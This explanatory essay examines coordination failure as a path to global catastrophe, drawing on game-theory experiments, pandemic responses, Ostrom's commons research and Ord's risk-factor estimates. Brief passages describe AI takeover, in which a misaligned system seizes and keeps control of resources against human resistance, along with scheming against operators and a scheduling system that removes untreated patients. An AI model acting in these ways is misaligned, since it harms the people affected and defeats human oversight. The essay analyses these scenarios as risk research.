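# Coordination failure as a path to catastrophe

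## The argument and its terms

Research on catastrophic risk has mostly dealt with particular dangers, such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers in the field think it may matter as much that people, organisations and states could lose the ability to act together, because a society in that condition might fail to handle a threat it had the knowledge and means to defeat. AI is part of this argument because it may weaken the shared information, trust and institutions that joint action depends on, even if it has no hostile aim.

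Suppose a new pathogen appears that laboratories can detect and doctors can treat. The government that finds it fears travel bans and lost trade, so it delays telling other governments, and they respond late. When they issue warnings, much of the public thinks the warnings are false or politically motivated and ignores them. States then bid against one another for tests and drugs, so supplies go to the highest bidders rather than to the places where the disease is spreading fastest. Millions of people die even though a test and a treatment existed from the start.

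COVID-19 was a harder problem than this, since no vaccine existed in the first months, but much of the same sequence occurred. The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), written by experts convened at the request of the World Health Organization (WHO), found that the world had ignored repeated warnings of a pandemic. According to WUSF (2021), the panel also called February 2020 "a lost month" in which governments could have acted to contain the virus. Once vaccines arrived, rich countries secured doses for more than 200% of their populations, mostly through direct deals with manufacturers, while fewer than 1% of people in the poorest countries had received a single dose. *The Lancet Commission on lessons for the future from the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) criticises governments for a lack of transparency and adds that many people, often influenced by misinformation, rejected precautions. It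 gives 6.9 million reported deaths and 17.2 million estimated deaths by the end of May 2022. Nobody can tell from those totals how many people a better coordinated response would have saved, because a virus this contagious would have killed many under any plausible response.

### The terms

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that does severe harm across the world. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people today, though the line is not sharp. COVID-19 killed roughly 0.2% of the world's population by the Commission's estimate, far below that threshold. A nuclear war followed by worldwide famine could exceed it.

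The narrower term "existential risk" means the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Liu, Lauta and Maas quote and largely accept his definition in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024). An asteroid large enough to kill everyone is the clearest example. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would also qualify, even if everyone were alive and well fed. Most imaginable global catastrophes are not existential, because the survivors could rebuild.

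Liu and his co-authors, who work on law and policy, borrow two further terms from the study of disasters. A hazard is the direct source of harm, such as a pathogen, a weapon or an AI system. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes a hazard do more harm than it otherwise would. An earthquake is a hazard, and buildings that collapse when the ground shakes are a vulnerability. The buildings must also stand in an earthquake zone, which the three authors call exposure, and they write the relation as a product:

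existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula can help people think about risk but cannot produce a number. It shows that a society's risk can rise while the hazards around it stay the same. The vulnerabilities Liu and colleagues list include a lack of global coordination on existential risks and an ingrained distrust of authorities, which weakens disaster response.

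Two recent Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo show both how useful the distinction is and how hard it is to apply. In September 2025 the government declared an outbreak within 24 hours of the first confirmed case. According to Musoke's *Hope rises in Bulape as DRC mounts swift Ebola response*, UN agencies flew in teams and vaccines, and within two weeks health workers were monitoring over 90% of patients' contacts, up from 19%. By then they had found 48 cases. By the time the authorities announced another outbreak in May 2026, 43 people had died. Six months later health workers were striking over unpaid wages and 80% of new cases were turning up outside health surveillance, according to AP's *Ebola Outbreak Remains Out of Control in DR Congo* (2026). WHO had counted 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths in the country by 29 November, according to Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills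 more than 6,000* (2026). But the 2026 outbreak came from the Bundibugyo virus, for which no approved vaccine existed, and armed fighting kept health teams out of some communities. Hazard and vulnerability were both worse, so it is unclear from this comparison how much each contributed.

In a collective action problem, all would gain from acting together, but each has reason not to or does not trust the others to. The talks on WHO's Pandemic Agreement include an example. Member states adopted the agreement in May 2025 without settling an annex on how countries would share dangerous pathogens, their genetic sequences, and the vaccines that companies develop from them. Every country would be safer if samples were shared quickly, but developed countries want anonymous access to the sequences. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* explains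 that developing countries would then hand over their data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines. A government that expects to receive vaccines last has a reason to withhold its samples. In November 2026 the states were aiming to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Coordination capacity is the ability of separate people, organisations or states to agree on a joint response and hold to it. It is one part of response capacity, which covers everything needed to meet a threat. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, distinguish it from the capacity to understand a problem and the capacity to carry out a remedy. Only coordination capacity was missing in the imagined epidemic above. Bombing a country's semiconductor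 factories removes some of its means to act, whereas political hostility that destroys trust may leave a country with its factories and experts but unable to get people to support a plan.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A hospital might train a scheduling system to shorten its waiting list, and the system might learn to do so by removing untreated patients, without any ill will towards them.

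### From single hazards to social weaknesses

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018) criticized researchers' tendency to take one event at a time and trace how it could kill everyone. Liu and his co-authors did not dispute the choice of events, but they thought that slower combinations of ordinary failures could also kill everyone, and might be more likely to. They also saw a danger in neat technical remedies, because a government that pays for more vaccine production may think it has done enough and leave its weak institutions as they are.

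Others then supplied terms for the indirect routes. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* introduced the term "risk factor" for a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without itself being the catastrophe. The "accumulative hypothesis", which had appeared by 2025, is that many smaller AI-caused harms weaken society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt suggested that most existential risks would involve some progressive loss of the capacity to respond, but conceded they had no tight argument for this.

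The concern has also reached official circles. In May 2026 the co-chairs of The Independent Panel wrote in the foreword to *A World Safer* (2026) that pandemics pose an existential risk, and they asked political leaders to deal with fragmentation and gaps in the system. That is a strong claim if "existential" is used in Bostrom's sense, because societies recovered even from the Black Death, which may have killed a tenth of humanity. All this shows that attention has shifted, but not that the weaknesses themselves have grown.

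### The argument in four premises

A short November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the plainest version of the view (Rudnev, 2025). Rudnev, who writes under a pseudonym, describes himself as a civil engineer from Dnipro in Ukraine who often worked in Russia before 2014. Over the next decade he watched the ties between the two countries dissolve, which he blames on the loss of a shared picture of reality as well as the war. He writes that promising technical approaches to pandemics, nuclear stability, climate change and AI all rest on the assumption that humanity will be able to coordinate when the time comes. He calls the loss of that ability a "meta-risk". The post is a useful statement of the idea but very thin evidence for it, because it rests on one case seen by one person. Rudnev himself asks whether he is overgeneralising.

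Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Some large dangers need a joint response.
2. The capacity for a joint response can be lost.
3. Something, possibly AI, is eroding that capacity or could erode it.
4. No substitute for it arrives in time.

The claim that a joint response is needed is the easiest of these to accept, as long as it is limited to some threats. No country can alone stop a pathogen that is already spreading in fifty others, although one country with a good enough rocket could in principle deflect an asteroid for everybody.

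To say that the capacity to coordinate can be lost is to claim more than that the world coordinates badly. If states have always coordinated this badly, the danger is real but old, and humanity has lived with it so far. Proponents need cases in which people lost an ability to act together that they once had, and it matters a good deal whether the loss lasted.

The claim that something could erode coordination capacity is a reason to keep watch. The claim that it is already doing so is stronger, because it means the risk is rising, and supporting it takes measurements over time. Liu and his co-authors made only the weaker claim about AI, suggesting that automation, cyberattacks, computer-generated propaganda and geopolitical disruption might damage the conditions for cooperation so much that states could no longer deal with other dangers, such as engineered organisms or climate change.

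Writers often leave unstated the last premise, that nothing can substitute for coordination, though much of the argument depends on it. A single powerful state might act for everyone, or a technical remedy might work without much cooperation. AI might also be a substitute. *Gradual disempowerment*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives several reasons for doubt, including that advanced AI systems could help people through such problems if the other risks from AI have been avoided. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt also expect that new tools could greatly increase humanity's capacity to respond. If they are right, the outcome depends on whether the technology helps people respond before it does serious harm.

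The argument needs all four premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives the first premise a probability of 0.8, and each later premise 0.8 given the earlier ones, is left with a probability of about 0.41 that all four are true. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about AI catastrophe in general, noting that evidence for one step in a causal chain does not automatically support the rest.

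### Likelier, worse, or the catastrophe itself

People who call coordination failure a catastrophic risk may mean that it makes a catastrophe more likely, as when rival states cannot agree on limits to a weapon and one of them uses it. They may instead mean that it makes a catastrophe worse once one has begun, or that a permanent loss of the ability to act together would itself be the catastrophe.

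For existential risk, the claims about likelihood and severity fit into one expression. Let C be a global catastrophe and E an existential catastrophe that grows out of it. Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C)

where P(E | C) is the chance that the global catastrophe, having happened, becomes an existential one. Poor coordination can raise P(C), for instance by letting an outbreak escape that an early warning would have stopped. It can also raise P(E | C), by leaving the survivors unable to share food or restore order. With invented figures of 10% for P(C) and 1% for P(E | C), the product is 0.1%. If poor coordination doubles both, the product is 0.4%. So a modest effect at each stage can make a large relative difference, while the absolute risk stays small.

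COVID-19 is mostly evidence about severity. The pandemic panel concluded that poor strategic choices, unwillingness to tackle inequality and an uncoordinated system together let the pandemic become "a catastrophic human crisis". The panel thus judged poor coordination to be one of several causes of the pandemic's severity, and its conclusion is not evidence about whether any catastrophe would be permanent.

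Anyone who claims that coordination failure is itself the catastrophe has to show that the failure would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome separate from extinction and from irreversible collapse. They define it as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and of any realistic way to regain it. A divided world that recovers after a century does not meet that definition. Some recoveries are much quicker. European states that were at war until 1945 signed a treaty for a common market in 1957. Someone who expects a future breakdown to be permanent has to explain what would prevent a similar recovery.

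### How the pathway differs from AI takeover

The best-known account of AI catastrophe is takeover, in which an AI system's own actions cause the harm. A capable, misaligned system that can act with little supervision gains control of resources or decisions and keeps it despite human resistance. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that even takeover requires no hostility, since more resources and continued operation could help a system pursue almost any goal.

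On the coordination pathway, something other than AI, such as a virus or a war, directly causes the harm, and AI contributes earlier. Suppose a political group uses a language model to write thousands of persuasive false stories about a vaccine. The model does exactly what its users want, so it is not misaligned with them. Two years later, an epidemic kills people who no longer believe the health authorities. Neither better alignment between the model and its users nor a rule for shutting down disobedient systems would have prevented those deaths. Conversely, a society with excellent institutions could still build a misaligned system by mistake.

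The two pathways can also combine. Governments that do not trust one another may fail to agree on limits for AI development, and one of them may then deploy a system that nobody can control. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt expect that a takeover would probably include a period in which people lost their capacity to respond.

Some people doubt that anything short of takeover could be existential. 80,000 Hours reports the view that AI systems are very unlikely to contribute to an existential catastrophe unless they are scheming, meaning secretly working against the people who run them. It reports this as an objection to worries about gradual disempowerment, the slow shift of influence from people to AI systems. The objection is strongest against the idea that lost coordination would be a catastrophe in its own right, because then nothing else would cause the permanent harm. It is weaker when a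 pathogen or nuclear weapons kill people and AI has only made people slower to agree on a defence.

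## What groups need in order to act against a shared danger

Collective action problems arise because people have a reason not to act or because they don't trust the others, and these two causes need different remedies. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows why.

### Two kinds of collective action problem

Suppose two neighbouring countries, A and B, must each decide whether to report new disease outbreaks promptly or conceal them. A report helps the neighbour prepare, but the reporting country loses trade. The invented numbers below show how well each country does, with A's result first.

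| | B reports | B conceals |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A conceals | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B reports, A gets 4 by concealing and 3 by reporting. If B conceals, A gets 1 by concealing and nothing by reporting. Whatever B does, A does better by concealing. The same is true for B, so both conceal and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing, arms races and perhaps the race between AI developers have a similar structure. Solving it requires changing the incentives. Promises alone are not enough, because A would gain by concealing even if it fully believed B's promise to report.

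Now suppose a country that reports its outbreaks also restricts trade with a neighbour that conceals outbreaks, and the neighbour loses 2 as a result.

| | B reports | B conceals |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A conceals | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The countries are now in a stag hunt, a game named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, although any one of them could leave to catch a hare. Each country's best choice is to report if the other reports and to conceal if the other conceals. If both report, or both conceal, neither can do better by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call such a stable outcome a Nash equilibrium.

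In a stag hunt, A needs assurance that B will report. If A thinks B will report with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from reporting and 2p + (1 − p) from concealing, so reporting is better once p is above one half.

It can be hard to tell why a government won't cooperate. In the dispute over pathogen samples, a reliable guarantee of vaccines would persuade a country to share if it fears getting nothing in return, but not if it wants to benefit from other countries' openness without sharing its own samples.

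### When disaster has a threshold

Some dangers become disasters only past a certain point. If debris in an orbit exceeds some level, for example, collisions could produce so many fragments that nobody could use the orbit. Avoiding this is a threshold public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped, but only if the total contribution reaches a target.

*On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) describes a laboratory game in which six people start with €40 each. If together they pay at least €120 into a fund (€20 each if split equally), each keeps whatever they did not pay. If they fall short, each loses 90% of what is left.

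| Total paid by the other five | A player who pays €20 keeps | A player who pays nothing keeps |
|---|---|---|
| €100 (€20 each) | €20 | €4 |
| €80 (one pays nothing) | €2 | €4 |
| €0 | €2 | €4 |

If the other five players pay their shares, the sixth player's €20 meets the target, and withholding it would cost that player €16. If nobody else pays, no player has enough money to reach the target alone, so any payment is wasted. Everyone paying €20 is therefore stable, and so is no one paying.

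Unequal splits can be stable too. Dannenberg and colleagues show that any division adding up to €120 is stable as long as nobody pays more than €36, because a player asked for more would rather pay nothing and keep €4. Four people could pay €30 each while the other two pay nothing. So a group whose members all want to reach the target can still disagree about who pays.

Larger groups need more trust among their members. In the example, paying €20 is better than paying nothing if the chance that all five others will pay their shares is more than one in nine. If the five decide independently, each must be at least 64% likely to pay. With the same payoffs and 192 others, as for a member state of the United Nations, each must be almost 99% likely to pay. Less trust is needed if some members can make up for others who do not pay.

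*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game. Each member of a six-person group received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 towards a €120 target in each of ten rounds. If the group missed the target, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the version. Ten groups played each version. Five reached the target at 90% risk, one at 50% and none at 10%.

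When failure carried a 10% risk of losing the money they had kept, the groups had little reason to try. A player who paid nothing could expect to keep €36 on average even if the group failed, compared with €20 for a player who paid a fair share in a group that succeeded. At 50% risk the two amounts were equal. Only the 90% version is clear evidence of a coordination failure. A player who paid nothing in a failing group could then expect to keep just €4, yet half the groups failed, even though everyone knew exactly how much their group needed.

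### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Outside the laboratory, the target a group must meet to avert a danger is usually uncertain. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how this affects cooperation, using 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before deciding, students made nonbinding proposals for the group total and nonbinding pledges of their own contributions.

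Eight of ten groups contributed enough chips to avoid the loss when they knew both its size and the number of chips needed. All ten avoided it when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, average contributions fell from 151 chips to 77, and nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss. The tenth still had a 93% chance of suffering it, and did.

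The arithmetic explains why the two kinds of uncertainty have such different effects. Suppose all ten players plan to contribute 15 chips and one considers holding back a €1 chip. If the target is known to be 150, this saves €1 and brings on a €15 loss. An uncertain loss that averages €15 leaves the comparison much the same. But if the target could lie anywhere in a range 100 chips wide, one chip fewer raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That costs the player €0.15 on average, plus the €0.05 the chip would have earned, so holding it back pays. For a range R chips wide, an expensive chip is worth contributing only if

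15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means that R can be at most 15.8. A narrow range leaves the players in a coordination game like the stag hunt, and a wider one puts them in a prisoner's dilemma.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested the prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using ranges on both sides of that line.

| Possible target (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
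|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, while every group in the 140–160 version suffered it. The results for the known target and the widest range match those from 2012, so the second paper probably reuses the 2012 groups and adds three new versions.

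### Whether the results held

Other experiments mostly find that an uncertain target makes cooperation harder, but they differ on how much. When Dannenberg and colleagues told their six-person groups that the target was €120, all ten reached it. When the target was to be drawn at random from values between €0 and €240, only two groups paid €120, and none did when the players also did not know the odds of the draw. Those counts overstate the harm done by a random draw with known odds. A group facing that draw does best on average by paying €100, since every euro paid leaves less to protect, and the groups paid €101. They paid only €83 when the odds were unknown. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews earlier experiments and finds mixed evidence on whether unknown odds do extra harm.

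*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a similar ten-round game with 240 people in Australia. Groups had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster when they knew the target and a 42% chance when they did not. The gap was large but much smaller than in the single-round games. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the known-target groups, although those groups resembled the others in age, sex and stated preferences.

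Some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the target to between $108 and $132. These groups had a 61% chance of avoiding disaster, but the samples were too small to rule out luck as the cause of the improvement. Another $2 or so from each player would have made the average group completely safe, but only two of the ten groups paid enough.

Researchers in Vienna got a less clear-cut result from a close copy of the single-round chip game. Six of ten groups met a known target, and when the target was uncertain, groups had an average 50% chance of meeting it, a difference small enough to be luck. The Vienna players mostly kept their pledges. They had no practice rounds, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players had first played five, in which they may have learned that pledges were unreliable.

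The Vienna team also tried a version in which every member had to reach the target individually. Nine of ten groups succeeded when they knew the target, but the average chance of success fell to 15% when they did not. Some real dangers also require every member to succeed. A disease, for example, can survive in the one country that fails to control it. Uncertainty about a threshold therefore makes cooperation harder, but it does not always cause the near-total collapse seen in the original chip games.

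### What joint action requires

The games point to five things that help separate parties act together: a shared picture of the danger, communication, credible promises, verification and enforcement.

When people disagree about how likely a danger is, some will see no reason to help prevent it. In Milinski's experiment, someone who thinks the risk is 90% has good reason to pay, while someone who thinks it is 10% has good reason not to, and neither is being selfish or foolish. AI-generated falsehoods could cause such disagreement. But a shared understanding of the danger is not enough, because the players in the chip games all had the same information about the uncertain target and most groups still failed.

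Communication lets a group choose among the stable outcomes and agree on who contributes what. Without it, people who are willing to contribute may each give too little because they guess wrongly what others will give. All ten of Dannenberg's groups with a known target succeeded after exchanging proposals, compared with half of Milinski's groups at 90% risk, which did not exchange proposals. The penalties also differed slightly, so communication may not explain the whole difference.

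In an earlier experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, three poor players had to pay the maximum for three rounds while three rich players paid nothing. The unequal pattern persisted when the players could then choose freely. When they could also announce what they would pay, the rich offered to make up for the poor, and success became much more likely. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication helped cooperative players persist after setbacks but had no effect on genuine free riders.

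A promise is more credible if the person making it has already contributed something. In Dannenberg's groups with unknown odds, proposals were a poor predictor of later payments, but first-round payments predicted them well (correlation 0.78). The early payments may not have caused the later ones, since generous groups may simply have given more from the start. When promises are not credible, people protect themselves by holding back. In the groups with unknown odds, 40% of players said they had paid less than planned because others paid little, compared with 3% where the target was known.

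Verification means checking whether others have done what they promised. Without it, cheats can go unnoticed and honest parties cannot prove they are honest. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Irwin's *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, a background paper for the World Bank, recommends more and faster public information about who is cooperating. The experiments are loosely consistent with that advice. An uncertain target did less damage in the ten-round games, where players saw everyone's payments after each round, than in Barrett and Dannenberg's single-round games.

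Enforcement penalizes parties that break their promises. Without it, a party in a prisoner's dilemma gains by defecting even if it trusts all the others. Irwin also recommends letting cooperators punish defectors without withdrawing their own cooperation. Otherwise, players in a threshold game can punish a defector only by ceasing to contribute, which makes the disaster more likely for everyone.

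The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, set a separate penalty for countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that if a country loses more from such restrictions than it gains from free-riding, it will want to join as long as it expects the others to. The penalty turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as the trade restrictions did in the outbreak example.

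Not every danger requires all five. When a threshold is known and crossing it would be very harmful, fear of the disaster can deter countries as a penalty would. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, concludes that treaties can then easily coordinate what countries do. The chip games with a known target had no enforcement, yet 98% of players kept their pledges. But the cooperation was fragile. In each of the two groups that failed, one person contributed far less than promised, which was enough to bring the loss on all ten members.

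### Cooperation without a central authority

Enforcement against global dangers may be possible even though no world government can enforce agreements between states. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found much evidence, at a smaller scale, that groups can enforce rules themselves. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* dealt with pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that many people use and any of them could ruin by taking too much. Many scholars had thought that only state control or private ownership could protect such resources, but Ostrom described communities that had protected them for generations under rules of their own.

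In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half of each fine, so he had a reason to look for them. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved to the next spot each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fisher whose turn it was would likely catch anyone who took his spot.

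Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements for sharing a resource tended to have several features in common. It was clear who could use the resource, the users could help change the rules, and penalties for a first offence were usually mild. The monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. Communities like these had all five things that the games suggest groups need, and they checked compliance and enforced the rules without a ruler above them.

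Ostrom also described failures, including other Turkish fisheries where people never managed to limit the catch. The successful communities had advantages that states often lack. Neighbours could easily watch one another and expected to deal with one another for the rest of their lives. They could also improve a bad rule after a poor season, whereas a global catastrophe may allow no second attempt. Dannenberg and colleagues cite Ostrom's work as a reason to expect cooperation where groups can establish and enforce norms, but add that countries have no settled norms for dividing the burden of climate change.

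Small groups of states may be able to develop such norms sooner than nearly two hundred states together. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, cite a growing literature on the merits and drawbacks of small negotiating clubs, and say most experts think these can coexist with global talks. But a club is of limited use when any country outside it could cause the danger.

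### From students to states

The experiments are much better evidence about how incentives work than about how likely states are to cooperate. Most of the players were students or other members of a university, and in Dannenberg's game they took home about €15 on average. Each version had only ten groups, so even the laboratory success rates are uncertain. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

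Cooperation should be easier for governments than for students in some ways. Governments have far more to lose, they deal with one another for decades, and they can offer payments or impose sanctions, which the anonymous players could not do. But cooperation is also harder for governments because each has to satisfy voters, companies and armed forces that disagree with one another. States also differ enormously in wealth and exposure to harm, while players in most of these games started out equal.

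The experimenters also settled in advance some of the questions that governments argue about most. Every player knew that a threshold existed, what kind of action would avoid it and when the game would end. Governments facing a new pathogen or an unfamiliar technology may have to agree on all three points before they can discuss who should pay.

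## How weaker coordination raises the risk from other dangers

A failure to agree on a joint response raises the risk of catastrophe only if it changes what happens when a pathogen, a war or a dangerous technology emerges. Toby Ord's concept of a risk factor can be used to quantify that effect.

### Ord's definition and his estimate for war

In *The Precipice*, Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compares the chance of catastrophe at different levels of the same condition. Take tension between the great powers, and let X be an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Call the lowest level of tension that people could reach L, the present level N and the highest possible level H. Tension is a risk factor if

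P(X | H) > P(X | L)

Tension adds P(X | N) − P(X | L) to the risk today, and it could add another P(X | H) − P(X | N) if relations got worse. If the risk were 10% at L, 12% at N and 20% at H, to use invented figures, tension would account for 2 percentage points of risk now and could add 8 more. People who think states have always coordinated badly are worried about the 2 points, while those who expect AI to erode coordination are worried about the 8. The EA Forum also defines a security factor, the opposite of a risk factor, as a condition that makes existential catastrophe less likely. Coordination capacity is a security factor if the argument about coordination is right.

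Ord applied the idea to war between great powers in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He described an imaginary button that would make such a war impossible for a century. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that pressing it would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because states would cooperate more on other dangers and build fewer weapons. He put the total risk at one in six, so the threat of great-power war would account for about 1.7 percentage points of it.

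Very little of that 1.7 points can come from nuclear war itself, because Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons at one in 1,000, or 0.1 points. The rest must come through other dangers, and the largest on his list are misaligned AI (one in ten) and engineered pandemics (one in 30). Rival states might handle these dangers worse because they distrust one another, or they might create them by developing new weapons. Only the first is a failure to coordinate against another danger, so Ord's figure is an upper limit on how much of the risk arises this way.

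A risk factor does the most harm when it worsens an already large danger. Ord illustrated this with rough numbers for climate change. Suppose extreme warming has a one in 20 chance of happening and would multiply the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic by ten. He puts that pandemic risk at about one in 10,000 per century, so the warming adds fewer than five chances in 100,000. But if the ordinary strain that climate change puts on governments raised the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth, it would add more than one percentage point, about 300 times as much. By the same reasoning, weaker coordination matters most if it makes people worse at handling the few largest threats.

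Ord thought the concept of a risk factor could both help and mislead people. It lets them compare diplomacy with asteroid tracking on one scale, and by his numbers, easing tension between America and China could matter far more. But almost any good cause, such as better schools, probably lowers some risk factor a little. He worried that people would use this to justify whatever they already wanted to do and would neglect specific threats that few others work on. The contributions of different factors also overlap, so they don't simply add up.

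In *The Precipice*, Ord called a war between great powers in the 2020s almost unthinkable. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, he judged that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made the situation markedly worse than anyone had expected when he wrote the book, though less dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis. New START, the main treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was due to expire two years later and could not be renewed, and he thought arsenals would probably grow. The MacArthur Foundation had also stopped funding work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, after supplying about 45% of the money for it.

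He also changed his mind about how people behave in an emergency. In the book he had expected humanity to unite against a clear and present danger, but during the pandemic he saw people unite for a few months and then polarise along the old national and political lines. He said that nuclear risk had risen and that none of his main estimates had moved very far. He did not give a new figure for war as a risk factor.

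### Three layers of defence

Ord's definition gives the size of an effect without explaining how it comes about. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence that a danger has to get through before it can kill everyone. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe and eventually recover. The chance that a given danger causes extinction is then

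p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global once it has started, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Coordination matters for prevention because some catastrophes start with a failure to coordinate. One group is what Cotton-Barratt et al. call commons risks, in which many people knowingly do something harmful because each gains from it, as with greenhouse gas emissions. Another group is conflict risks, such as wars that leave every side worse off than a settlement would have. Asteroid impacts, laboratory accidents and terrorism do not start this way, but states can still help one another prevent them. For example, a safety rule for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses protects much less if researchers can move the work to a country without the rule.

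Response depends most on coordination when damage grows in many steps, as in an epidemic, because people then have time to act. If cases double every week and governments take four weeks to agree on travel rules, they face 16 times as many cases as on the first day. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that cooperation is harder when communication is limited, when it is hard to see who has defected and when trust has fallen, which fits the results of the laboratory games. With some dangers, though, there is nothing to coordinate at this stage. Once a large enough asteroid hits, g is close to 1 whatever governments do.

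Coordination probably matters least for bare survival. Submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone with several years of stored food might live through a catastrophe without help. Closer ties between countries may make survival harder, because specialised economies need parts and food from far away. Coordination would matter more for recovery, because survivors would have to share seeds, fuel and skills, and might have to keep the peace without a working government.

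One weakness can therefore damage several layers of defence at once. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors give the example of regional wars, which could hinder global cooperation and so weaken many defences even if the wars never spread.

### When the layers fail together

In March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the power grid, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. A single event thus disabled nearly all of the plant's power sources. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they all depend on the same thing. The operators needed generators that would survive whatever cut off the grid.

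The same thing can happen to the three layers. Suppose each fails 20% of the time, independently of the others. All three then fail together 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. Suppose instead that all three depend on coordination, which has a 20% chance of being broken.

| | Coordination sound (80%) | Coordination broken (20%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer fails | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| All three fail | 0.1% | 21.6% | 4.4% |

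Each layer still fails 20% of the time overall, because 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. But the chance that all three fail is now

0.8 × 0.1³ + 0.2 × 0.6³ = 0.044

which is 5.5 times as high as before. Broken coordination accounts for 98% of these total failures, although it is present only a fifth of the time.

When one layer fails, the next is more likely to fail too. If prevention has failed, coordination is probably broken (the chance is now 60%), so the chance that response also fails is 40% instead of 20%. If response has failed as well, the chance that resilience fails is 55%. Multiplying 0.2, 0.4 and 0.55 gives the same 4.4%. The formula p = c × g × e is still correct, as long as g and e are the chances of failure after the earlier layers have failed. Anyone who tested each layer separately and multiplied the results would get 0.8%, which greatly underestimates the risk. Cotton-Barratt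 and his co-authors acknowledge that they did not consider how the layers affect one another.

This is the strongest form of the argument that coordination failure is a catastrophic risk. It requires only that coordination is broken when a serious danger arrives and that several defences depend on it. The breakdown doesn't have to be permanent, catastrophic in itself, or caused by the danger, though if the danger did cause it, the problem could worsen over time.

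Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that "double catastrophes" would add much risk only if the two disasters were correlated, and that he found it hard to construct a convincing case. If two disasters are independent and each has a one in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both is only one in 10,000. A shared dependence on coordination is one way for disasters to be correlated. The deadliest accident in aviation history, on Tenerife in 1977, is a small-scale example of one event undoing the protection against another. After a terrorist attack at a different airport, diverted planes crowded the taxiways at Tenerife. Planes had to taxi along the runway, and two collided there.

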